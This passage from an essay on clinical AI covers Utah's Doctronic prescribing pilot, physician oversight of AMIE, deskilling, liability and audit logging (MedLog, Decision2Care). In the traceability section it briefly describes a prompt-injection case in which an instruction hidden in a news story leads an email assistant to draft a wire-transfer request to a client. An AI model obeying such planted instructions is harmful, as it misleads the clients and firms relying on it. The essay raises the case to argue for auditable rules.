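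These figures come from a small sample, and the physicians worked for Doctronic. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board add that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation had begun. However, the physicians judged each case from the information the software had gathered, so they could all agree with it on a wrong answer if, for example, the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis.

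One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could reduce unnecessary escalations, but it would change the deferral rule after the physicians tested it. The extra approvals would come from cases the software used to escalate, which are probably harder than average, so the 91% figure wouldn't apply to them.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal. The office has since tightened the terms. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own, plus the office's approval.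 This is an improvement, since 250 blood-pressure renewals reveal little about antidepressants. But 250 is still a small number for detecting rare harm. Even if none of the 250 patients in a group came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

Doctronic was still in phase one in October 2026, when the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician had to approve every recommendation. This put the software at A2, despite the publicity about autonomous prescribing. It is unclear whether the pilot has been extended. The office's FAQ page gives its term as October 2025 to October 2026 and describes any continuation as a new decision, while the board dates the 12-month agreement to January 2026. On 4 November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit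 In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the programme after the board's protest, but did not mention an extension.

The same article describes a newer Utah pilot that reaches delegation faster. Nolla Health's app began prescribing eight acne creams and gels on 5 October. At first, a physician reviews each prescription before the pharmacy receives it. After 100 patients, the app sends prescriptions without waiting, and a physician reviews them weekly. After another 400, the physician need only check a monthly sample of at least 10%. Weekly review can't stop the first bad prescription, but for a cream that may redden the skin, stopping the mistake from recurring might be enough.

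### Consultations with a physician's approval

AMIE is Google's experimental system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a "guardrailed" version that defers every decision to a physician. It interviews the patient by text, and a separate program checks each of its replies and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice meant for that patient. AMIE then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either authorises the message or arranges to speak to the patient directly.

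In the study, actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. One comparison group consisted of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the other of primary-care physicians with less than five years' independent experience. Both worked under the same restrictions as AMIE. AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the final decisions after review were also better. Physicians spent less time reviewing AMIE's work than whole consultations had taken in earlier research.

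Under the deferral rule, this design reduces the effort each review takes, not the number of reviews. But the physician sees AMIE's diagnosis before forming her own, which is the situation in which the error rate rose from 8% to 17.6% in the example. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to clinicians, who are not used to interviewing patients without giving advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them.

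The four systems also differ in who controls them.

| System | Who sets the limits | Who sees or hears about a difficult case | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | The trial's designers, through the rule on risk scores | One or two radiologists, who see every mammogram | The screening programme, by returning to double reading |
| UpDoc | The patient's clinician, within the software's options | The patient, who has to contact a clinician; the clinician after repeated decreases | The clinician, by changing the plan; the patient, by not taking the dose |
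| Doctronic | Utah's AI office and licensing division, with the company | A company physician; a pharmacist can also escalate | The physician, for one renewal; the state, for the whole pilot |
| Guardrailed AMIE | The researchers, who banned individual advice | The overseeing physician, who sees every case | The overseeing physician, by withholding the message |

### When to narrow or withdraw permission

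A division of work that was right when a hospital adopted it can become wrong. For the ordinary infections in the example, review costs 4 in total, so the software should stop acting alone once its error rate exceeds 4%. Liu and Liu want software to lose permissions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold, and four such conditions come up repeatedly.

The software estimates its own error rate from data on earlier patients, so it may report 2% for someone unlike any of them. Because that estimate is a poor safeguard for unfamiliar patients, developers and regulators often exclude groups in advance. UpDoc's labelling rules out type 1 diabetes, and Utah's prescribing pilots have excluded emergencies and patients whose condition is unstable. A written exclusion works only if the software can detect that it applies, which it may fail to do when patient data are missing.

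Doctronic has access to pharmacy dispensing records but not necessarily to the patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that may be missing: a kidney test showing that a diabetes drug is no longer safe at the current dose, a hospital's recent decision to stop a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data, or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a patient taking an antidepressant. Physician review helps little if the physician can't see these facts either, because her error rate rises along with the software's.

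The memorandum recommends encouraging access to the record, or a telehealth appointment, rather than requiring it, mainly because ordinary care often goes ahead without the record too. In most states, for example, pharmacists can give emergency refills from dispensing history alone. The memorandum adds that requiring the record would exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, and that patients who stop taking their drugs come to harm. These points are fair, since the harms of requiring review include what happens to people who never get one. But the memorandum concedes that the comparison with ordinary care is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine her.

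Two of its other reasons are weaker. One is that physicians review every renewal, but that review will end when the pilot reaches phase two. The other is that the approved list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most, yet a few pages later the document asks for current laboratory results before the software releases the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which were still on the list.

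The memorandum's later pages are a good model for narrowing a permission without ending it. They propose removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the drugs the software may renew. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before each refill, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would get 30 days' supply at first and see a physician at about day 90. The software could never renew a short course of steroids by itself. Utah has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

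Drift is a change over time in the patients, the data or the software's performance. It is easy to miss after delegation, because the physicians who used to catch mistakes no longer see most cases. If the software's error rate on ordinary infections rises from 2% to 5%, the hospital should return those cases to physicians, but it will notice the increase only if someone keeps checking a sample of cases. Physicians' error rate can also drift, because those who now see only the hardest infections may get better at them or may be more tired.

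The last condition is that no reviewer is available. Suppose no physician can see the harder infection until tomorrow, and the hospital assigns waiting a penalty of 15. The total penalty for deferral is now 24 (8 + 1 + 15), against 20 for the software, so the rule gives the case to the software even though it is wrong a fifth of the time. The hospital could instead let the software order a first dose that is safe for nearly everyone and leave the full course to the physician.

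Some health systems face this choice permanently. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in places without a trained reader, including parts of Tanzania. In an early validation there, the software had an area under the curve of 0.84, meaning that it would score a random patient with tuberculosis higher than a random person without it about 84% of the time. Brown and Yamoah argue that such systems must always let a human overrule them, and that patients should know a machine read their X-ray. Theirs is a position paper with no data on what patients know or want. If a clinic has nobody who can overrule the software, switching it off may mean that no one reads the X-ray, which could be worse for the patient.

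The case for withdrawing the software's permission when physicians are unreachable is stronger if the evidence for it came from supervised use and the patient can safely wait. Doctronic's results so far all come from cases that physicians checked. If its physicians were unreachable for a weekend, the software could hold its prescription renewals until Monday. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency supply of many drugs for up to 30 days without the prescriber's approval, so most patients wouldn't have to miss a dose.

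## Whether a clinician's final say secures safety and accountability

In most of the systems described so far, a clinician has the final say. Developers usually present this as the main safeguard, and it also seems to settle who answers when something goes wrong. Written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A clinician approves each decision before it takes effect.
2. She can recognise the software's errors.
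3. She has the time and the power to act on what she notices.
4. She can therefore fairly answer for the result.

The first premise is false whenever an order takes effect by default. It also covers only what the software proposes. If sepsis software misses a patient, no alert appears, and the clinician has nothing to approve or reject.

The third premise depends on staffing and rank. A physician with forty insulin orders due in twenty minutes has thirty seconds to check each patient's glucose reading, meal and kidney function. Whether a clinician has the power to block a decision is harder to judge from outside. In the disputed story of the newborn's discharge, the baby went home even though every nurse refused to sign.

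### Skills that automation may wear away

The second premise already looks doubtful, since even physicians with training in AI did worse when its advice contained errors. An older argument suggests that the problem could grow with use. In a paper on automated industrial processes, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and, if it fails, to call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires manual skill, and working out what went wrong requires cognitive skill. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that physical skills decline without use and that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. Monitoring also takes skill, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what they were looking for.

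If software prescribes for all the ordinary urinary infections and physicians see only the difficult ones, physicians lose the routine practice that taught them what a sensible prescription looks like. They need that practice most for the difficult cases they still handle.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the video. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 performed without AI in the three months after, when the centres used the tool in only some procedures. The 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000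 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding one in the later procedures were 0.69 times those in the earlier ones.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed over those months. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect detection considerably. The average number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed. It also seems unlikely that physicians with an average of 28 years' experience lost a skill in three months. They may have got used to looking less carefully. Zhou mentions an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled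 a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on.

A larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Inexperienced endoscopists found one in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal, but the difference between the first and last figures disappeared after adjustment. Experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures, respectively. Their odds of finding one after removal were 0.93 times those before AI (0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a modest loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate.

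The two studies measured different things. Three of the seven inexperienced Norwegians did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The Polish endoscopists also still had AI for some of their patients, whereas the Norwegians knew it had been removed and may have concentrated harder. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. For now, deskilling is a plausible risk, but the evidence for it is weak. Hospitals could guard against it by having clinicians do some of their work without AI, but the patients treated that way would miss any benefit the AI provides.

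### Blame for a system one barely controls

If any of the first three premises is false, it may be unfair to hold the clinician to the fourth. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses accidents involving automated systems to describe how people can wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, which EPIC quotes, the human operator absorbs the moral and legal force of a failure, which protects the technological system. The blog Memex cites the control-room operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France flight and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car as examples.

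A physician who signs forty insulin orders in twenty minutes is in a similar position. If one dose is wrong, her signature is the easiest fact for an investigator to find. The investigator is much less likely to notice the hospital's decision to give her forty orders, or the developer's decision to display them as a list with one "sign all" button. Elish's examples don't establish how often this happens in medicine, but they show why a signature is poor evidence that the signer was in control.

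Someone who accepts this criticism can either give clinicians fewer cases, better information and more power to refuse, or stop relying on their approval.

### The case for letting software decide

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), an essay in JAMA, takes the second direction. It argues that AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, in "cognitive" tasks such as taking a history, making a diagnosis and managing chronic disease. It also claims that once software is consistently better than physicians, a physician who checks it will tend to make its results worse.

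This can sound paradoxical, but the arithmetic is simple. A reviewer corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

software's error rate × share of errors she corrects > software's success rate × share of right answers she overturns

Suppose a physician reviews 1,000 software decisions, correcting 40% of the errors but overturning 4% of the right answers. If the software is wrong 200 times, she corrects 80 errors and adds 32, so the total falls to 152. If it is wrong only 50 times, she corrects 20 and adds 38, so the total rises to 68. Her review now increases the number of errors because the software has improved, even though she works just as carefully. It might still be worthwhile if the 20 errors she corrects would have killed patients and the 38 she adds cause only short delays.

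Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists much of the essay's evidence. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as accurately as physicians, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomised trial, patients reached the right insulin dose in a median of 15 days when voice software adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days when physicians did. The essay also cites the finding that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

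MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated health record, comes closer to doing a physician's whole job. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) reports a test of MIRA on more than 500 real cases rebuilt in a simulated emergency department. MIRA questioned virtual patients, whose answers came from real records. It also ordered tests and proposed diagnoses and treatments. It could choose from more than 85,000 possible actions, and the physicians it was compared with had the same tools.

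The Hindustan Times column gives MIRA's diagnostic accuracy as 87.8% over 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making*, from pharmaphorum, more cautiously describes MIRA's overall performance as similar to that of two groups of physicians and better for some conditions, notably pancreatitis.

Bao and colleagues later ran a newer version, MIRA-v2, with three different language models. Accuracy ranged from 86.5% to 92.8% on the 437 admissions in MIRA-v2's own benchmark, and from 84.4% to 87.3% on 109 admissions they added. The model that scored best on the benchmark lost more than five points on the added cases, which may have been harder. Bao and colleagues also had trouble comparing software with MIRA's four board-certified physicians, because nobody has published which admissions those physicians read.

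The second major comparison used real emergency records. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) randomly selected 80 patients whom a Boston hospital had admitted from its emergency department over two weeks, and retrieved data for 79. At each of three stages, OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced internal-medicine physicians each listed up to five diagnoses, using only the text available at that stage. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing their source. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

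| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

At triage, o1 was right in 52 cases and the physicians in 43 and 38. The final version, published in Science in April 2026, has 76 cases and similar results. Epocrates reports triage figures of 67.1% for the model and 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. Since o1 dates from 2024, a current model would probably do better.

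### What these comparisons leave untested

Neither study tested software working without clinicians, because clinicians had produced the records. At the second stage, o1 read the emergency physician's examination findings and her reasoning about the case. It was evidently doing more than repeating her opinion, because its lead was largest at triage, where it had the least of this information. But even there, a nurse had chosen what to write down. Buckley, one of the study's lead researchers, told TechTarget that physical examinations and medical images remain hard or impossible for AI in some cases.

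The Boston sample also left out everyone the emergency department sent home. Some of the most dangerous mistakes occur in that group, such as giving antacids to a patient whose chest pain comes from an undiagnosed heart attack. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often more about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately than about the exact diagnosis.

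Old records can't show what would have happened under different treatment, either. If MIRA prescribes a drug that the real patient never received, researchers can check the prescription against a guideline, but they can't observe whether the drug would have helped the patient or caused an allergic reaction. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons of AI with physicians use simulated cases, and concludes that these comparisons don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

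*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* makes a related objection to the JAMA essay. Hospitals have spent decades measuring whether staff follow recommended steps, and have learned that better scores don't always mean healthier patients. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, where better records didn't clearly lead to fewer treatment failures. But clinicians there often ignored good advice, so a supporter of machine authority could also cite the trial.

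The missing experiment would randomly assign real patients to software acting within limits or to the same software with a clinician approving each decision, and then track their health. Until someone runs it for a given task, the claim that approval makes patients safer is only slightly better tested than the claim that it makes them less safe.

### Duties that better software might not take over

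Rodman, a senior researcher on the o1 study, still thinks physicians are needed. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a commentary that he and Parsons published in October. They accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing what to do next is different because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Trials and guidelines describe the patients whom researchers studied, while real patients often have several illnesses, little money or different goals. A physician may therefore have good reason to depart from the textbook answer, and someone has to be accountable for that decision. Rodman and Parsons describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty".

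Parts of this depend on accuracy. If a treatment fails because the patient can't afford it, software that checked whether the patient could afford it might have chosen better. Brodeur and colleagues also tested an early version of o1 on five written cases about managing patients. It scored a median of 86% on marking schemes written by experts, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources. Software can evidently do well at managing patients' care when experts agree on what counts as a good answer.

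Clinical intuition also bears on accuracy. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), Ackerson recalls intensive-care patients whose scans and scores had not changed, but who she felt were getting worse. She acted on that feeling, and says the outcome would otherwise have been different. Her account is a good reason to test whether experienced staff notice signs that the data don't show. Such a test would also have to count the times their instinct was wrong.

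Other parts of the case for a clinician's final say don't depend on the software's accuracy. Suppose software accurately predicts that a blood thinner would lower an elderly patient's yearly risk of stroke from 5% to 2% and raise her risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 3%. These numbers don't determine whether she should take the drug. She may dread another stroke more than anything, or she may have watched her husband die of a bleed. This is a reason to give the patient the choice and have a physician help her think it through, but it doesn't by itself show that a physician must approve every prescription.

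Parsons and Rodman also say that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". This is probably true, though the effect could be good or bad. Fear of blame makes some physicians more careful and leads others to order scans mainly to protect themselves.

Someone has to answer for a decision however accurate the software becomes, but it doesn't follow that this person must approve each case. UpDoc's clinicians can answer for the dose limits they set without seeing every dose. Parsons and Rodman might not consider this enough, since they think ownership is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in its outcome. By that standard, a clinician who signs forty orders in twenty minutes doesn't own those decisions either. Their argument supports giving the final say to a physician who has thought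 about the patient, and most approval screens require much less.

### Who should be liable

Liability is the legal side of accountability, and mostly concerns who pays for harm. Two invented cases show how much depends on the rule.

In the first case, a faulty update makes the insulin tool propose 12 units when the patient needs 6. The physician signs the order along with forty others, and the patient's blood glucose falls dangerously low. In the second case, software warns of a clot in a patient's lung, though nine in ten of these warnings have been false alarms. The physician decides that the patient has strained a muscle and sends him home, where he dies of the clot.

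The table simplifies four ways of assigning liability. Actual law varies between countries and often combines them.

| Who pays | Physician accepts the wrong dose | Physician rejects the correct warning |
|---|---|---|
| The physician, if careless | She pays if a careful colleague would have noticed the 12 units | She pays if a careful colleague would have ordered a scan |
| The hospital, for care on its premises | It pays, whether or not she was careless | It pays, whether or not she was careless |
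| The developer, for a defective product | It pays, because the update was faulty | It probably pays nothing, unless so many false alarms count as a defect |
| Each party, by its ability to prevent the harm | Mostly the developer, then the hospital for the workload | Mostly the physician, then whoever set the alarm threshold |

If liability depends only on whether the physician was careless, the first patient may receive no compensation, because a physician isn't careless for missing an error that no careful colleague would have spotted in thirty seconds. If a court instead finds that the physician should have spotted it, she becomes what Elish calls a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure, and the developer has little reason to test its next update more thoroughly.

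In the second case, hindsight is the main danger. Of 100 warnings like this one, 10 are right. A physician who scans every patient orders 90 unnecessary scans, and one who scans nobody misses 10 clots. A court sees only the patient who died, and the software's correct warning makes the physician look reckless. If courts regularly punish rejected warnings more severely than accepted mistakes, physicians are safest accepting every warning. Conversely, if following usual practice protects physicians from claims, they have a reason to reject unusual advice even when they suspect it is right. The liability rule therefore affects whether physicians exercise any judgement when they have the final say.

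Making the hospital compensate patients first is practical because a patient can rarely tell whether a physician, a software setting or an update caused the harm. The hospital also controls staffing and chose the software. After paying, the hospital could recover money from the developer, unless their contract limits this or makes the hospital's clinicians responsible for checking every output.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) offers a way to think about such contracts, based on how much it costs to verify an output and how easily responsibility for it can move from one organisation to another. When checking is expensive or responsibility is hard to transfer, Hydari and Muzaffar expect one organisation to keep control of the evidence, review and sign-off, even if other companies' software does much of the work. On this reasoning, a developer whose software recommends doses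 too complicated to check in thirty seconds shouldn't be able to hand over responsibility for them when it sells the software. The paper illustrates the theory with examples, but nobody has yet tested it on real disputes.

They also describe "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's rules move into informal instructions to an AI agent. If someone on the ward tells the insulin tool in plain language not to flag doses below 15 units, that rule may have no owner, version history or test. The 12-unit dose would then pass without a flag, and the hospital might struggle to find out why.

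Delegating decisions to a tool makes accountability even harder to assign. According to epocrates, regulation and liability are still based on the assumption that a human is supervising. If an insulin tool acts within preset limits, the closest thing to a supervisor might be the physician who approved those limits months earlier. She could reasonably be held responsible for a limit that was too high, but hardly for a later update to the tool. A hospital that wanted the developer to pay would need to prove which version had calculated the dose.

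## What must be recorded for a decision to be auditable

The hospital in the insulin case can prove which version calculated the dose only if its systems recorded the version number at the time. Hospitals have to plan for auditability before anything goes wrong, because a reviewer reconstructing and testing a decision can rarely recover information that nobody recorded.

### Transparency, explanation and traceability

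Software is transparent if outsiders can find out how it works and what it is for. Developers may publish the code, or a model card that describes a model's design, test results and known limits. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that such documents describe a model before deployment and don't record how anyone uses it afterwards. A hospital can therefore run open software and still have no record of what it recommended for a particular patient.

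An explanation gives reasons for one output. If a language model writes a good explanation of why a patient has pneumonia, but the text disappears when the physician closes the window, a reviewer has nothing to examine. A reviewer can also test a system that gives no explanation. If a hospital stored a neural network that issues alerts, with all its inputs and outputs, a reviewer could change the patient's heart rate, rerun the case and see whether the alert still fires, even though nobody could read the network's reasoning.

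Traceability is the ability to follow a result back to its origins, for example from a dispensed drug to the order, the recommendation behind the order and the software version that produced the recommendation. An auditor also needs a standard to judge the result by. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, give the example of an assistant that drafts emails for a financial firm. An attacker hides an instruction in a news story, the assistant copies it into a draft that tells a client to wire money, and a busy manager sends the email. The logs show the whole chain of reasoning, but nobody had written a rule that news stories may inform summaries but not produce recommendations, so the software had nothing to check the draft against. A hospital has a similar problem if its log shows that software released 8 units of insulin but nobody recorded that day's dose limit.

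### One missed clot

Suppose a 54-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain and a cough, ten days after a knee operation. At 14:05, a language-model assistant reads her chart, retrieves two guidelines and gives pneumonia a probability of 0.62 and pulmonary embolism 0.21. At 15:10, the senior physician sends her home with antibiotics. Two days later she collapses, and a scan shows a large clot in her lung. A hospital committee reviews the case six weeks later.

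The table shows what a full decision record would contain in this invented case, and what the committee couldn't find out if one item were missing.

| Item | What the record contains | Question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data as they stood | At 14:05 the laboratory had not finished a D-dimer test, which is often raised when there is a clot; the chart now shows a high result | Did the software overlook the result, or did it not have it yet? |
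| Model and prompt versions | The day before, the hospital had changed the prompt to ask for one leading diagnosis | Did the change contribute, and could it affect other patients? |
| Retrieved sources | A pneumonia guideline and an out-of-date guideline on clots | Did the software use old advice? |
| Output and uncertainty | Pneumonia 0.62, pulmonary embolism 0.21 | Did the software miss the clot or rank it second? |
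| Display | "Pneumonia likely", with the rest behind a "more" button | Could a physician see the 0.21 without looking for it? |
| Who saw it | A junior doctor opened the output; the senior physician never did | Did the person who made the decision know about the advice? |
| Action and reason | Discharge; the senior physician noted that the patient was on a blood thinner | Did she consider a clot and reject it, or never think of it? |
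| Times | D-dimer result at 14:40, output opened at 14:50, discharge at 15:10 | Could anyone have acted on the result before the patient left? |
| Outcome | Clot found two days later | Did anything go wrong at all? |

With the full record, the committee's most useful finding is probably that nobody acted on a high D-dimer result that was available for half an hour before the patient left. If the record held only the output and the outcome, the committee would probably blame the software.

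The first row is easy to record incorrectly because a chart changes. A reviewer who opens it six weeks later sees the D-dimer result beside everything else and may assume the software had it too. The record therefore needs a copy of the inputs, or a reference to the exact version of the chart the software read.

The record should also include the age of each measurement. Noori and colleagues logged an early-warning model that recalculated the risk of each patient in a Bern intensive care unit every five minutes. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that clinicians order fewer tests when they are less worried. A nurse who watched the score fall could easily have thought the patient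 was improving. Earlier tests of the model had found only a minor effect, but they had left out periods with missing measurements, which is when the problem arises.

The outcome can mislead reviewers too. A scan two days later doesn't prove that the clot was there at the first visit, and recorded diagnoses are sometimes only approximate. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 181 of an agent's diagnoses. In 4.4% of cases, they considered the agent's diagnosis valid even though it disagreed with the hospital's. The paper also describes a patient with an inflamed tag of fat on the bowel. The agent's diagnosis agreed with the radiologist's report, but the hospital had recorded diverticulitis, apparently because the coding system had no code for the actual condition.

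### A standard record for clinical AI

Electronic health records already keep audit logs with the times of users' actions, but Noori and colleagues point out that these logs don't capture the use of AI. Their proposed standard, MedLog, creates a record each time a model runs. It has nine fields:

- a header with times and identifiers
- the model and its version
- the user
- the patient or other subject
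- the inputs
- internal material, such as retrieved documents and confidence scores
- the outputs meant for people
- the outcome
- user feedback

The software writes the first five fields when the model starts and adds the others as they become available. This leaves a record even if the model crashes before producing any output, so an auditor can tell a crash from a case where nobody ran the model.

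MedLog covers most of the table above. It has no separate field for the screen layout or the clinician's reason, although the output and feedback fields could hold them. The internal material is optional, so a hospital that leaves it out may lose the guideline text the software retrieved. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to link an output to one clinician in a hospital team than in an outpatient clinic. In the clot case, an entry that named only "emergency department" as the user would not show that the senior physician never saw the advice.

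### How Decision2Care makes decisions

An agent based on a language model usually leaves a transcript of its text and the tools it used. Decision2Care, which Bao and colleagues described in November 2026, makes none of its decisions by writing text. One part, the decision model, returns probabilities. The other, the controller, is ordinary software that turns those probabilities into actions by fixed rules. A diagnosis proceeds as follows:

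1. The decision model receives a structured record, which at first contains the patient's sex and the history of the illness.
2. The controller poses a multiple-choice question about what to do next. The options are to examine the patient, check vital signs, order laboratory tests, order imaging, read the list of home medicines or make the final diagnosis. The model gives every option a probability, and the controller chooses the most probable one.
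3. More questions settle the details. Many are yes-or-no questions, such as whether to order a particular blood test now. The controller selects the test if the probability of "yes" is at least 0.5.
4. The controller adds the results to the record and goes back to step 2, until the model chooses to make the final diagnosis or runs out of other options.
5. The model selects a diagnosis by working through a tree of disease codes, from broad chapters to individual codes.
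6. A last yes-or-no question asks whether this is the patient's main diagnosis. The probability of "yes" is the system's confidence.

Bao and colleagues call these questions "typed" because each has a fixed form of answer. The software logs every question, the patient information available at that point, the probabilities, and the rule the controller applied.

One of their cases is a pulmonary embolism that a clinician could easily have missed. The patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after surgery to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the model assigned a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, although the gallbladder had already been removed, and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism. The probability of embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT scan and to 0.96 after a chest CT scan. From these probabilities, a reviewer can see how uncertain the diagnosis would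 have been if the investigation had ended with the first scan.

Bao and colleagues obtained these running probabilities separately, by asking the model an extra question about the information saved at each step, and the probabilities did not determine which test came next. Although the log is detailed, it can't show why the model arrived at 0.45 instead of, say, 0.20, because the model's internal workings remain opaque.

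### Removing a result and running the case again

Bao and colleagues removed one source of information from each finished chart and had the model diagnose the patient again, to find out which evidence the diagnosis depended on. Without the results for lipase and amylase, enzymes that leak into the blood when the pancreas is inflamed, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points among the pancreatitis patients who had those results. Removing any other single source left their accuracy unchanged. A physician would hope to see this pattern. However, there were only 37 such patients, so the fall amounts to about 20 diagnoses. Across all the diseases, removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 points among the patients who had one. Removing the vital signs, physical examination or routine blood tests changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

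These small changes don't prove that the model ignored the examination, because charts, like exam questions, often contain redundant evidence. The experiment also started from finished charts. In a full re-run, the agent might notice that the lipase was missing and order a different test.

A re-run can also produce a different answer when nothing has changed. When Bao and colleagues repeated the same treatment questions with the same information, 73 of 3,875 "yes" decisions (about 2%) fell below the 0.5 cut-off. Such changes are uncommon, but one could determine whether a patient receives a drug. An auditor should therefore repeat the original case several times before attributing a change to the missing result.

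### Comparison with MIRA-v2

Bao and colleagues compared Decision2Care with MIRA-v2, the agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, on 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. MIRA-v2 measures its confidence by diagnosing each patient five times and checking how well the answers agree, whereas Decision2Care needs only one run.

| System | Accuracy | Median time per run | Cost of all 546 cases, with confidence | Errors in the 269 most confident cases |
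|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 2.2 seconds | $1.31 | 4 |
| MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 92.7 seconds | $102.60 | 9 |
| MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 92.4 seconds | $345.50 | 5 |
| MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 100.1 seconds | $398.50 | 3 |

Low cost and high speed help auditing because a reviewer can repeat a case many times. But Decision2Care was significantly less accurate than MIRA-v2 with either of the two stronger language models. With Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was equivalent to about 28 of the 546 patients. More than half of it came from patients with inflamed gallbladders, which Decision2Care often recorded as gallstones without inflammation. A different decision model did better on these cases with the same controller, so the multiple-choice format may not be the cause.

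Decision2Care also had one advantage in the comparison because it received the written history directly, which for 164 patients included information about what had happened in the emergency department. MIRA-v2 had to get the history by questioning a simulated patient that was instructed to limit what it revealed about those events.

Decision2Care had a confidence of at least 0.70 in 269 cases and was right in 265 of them. The other four cases all involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each, a single imaging report raised the model's confidence from a range of 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. When Bao and colleagues removed that report, the model gave the correct diagnosis in three of the four cases.

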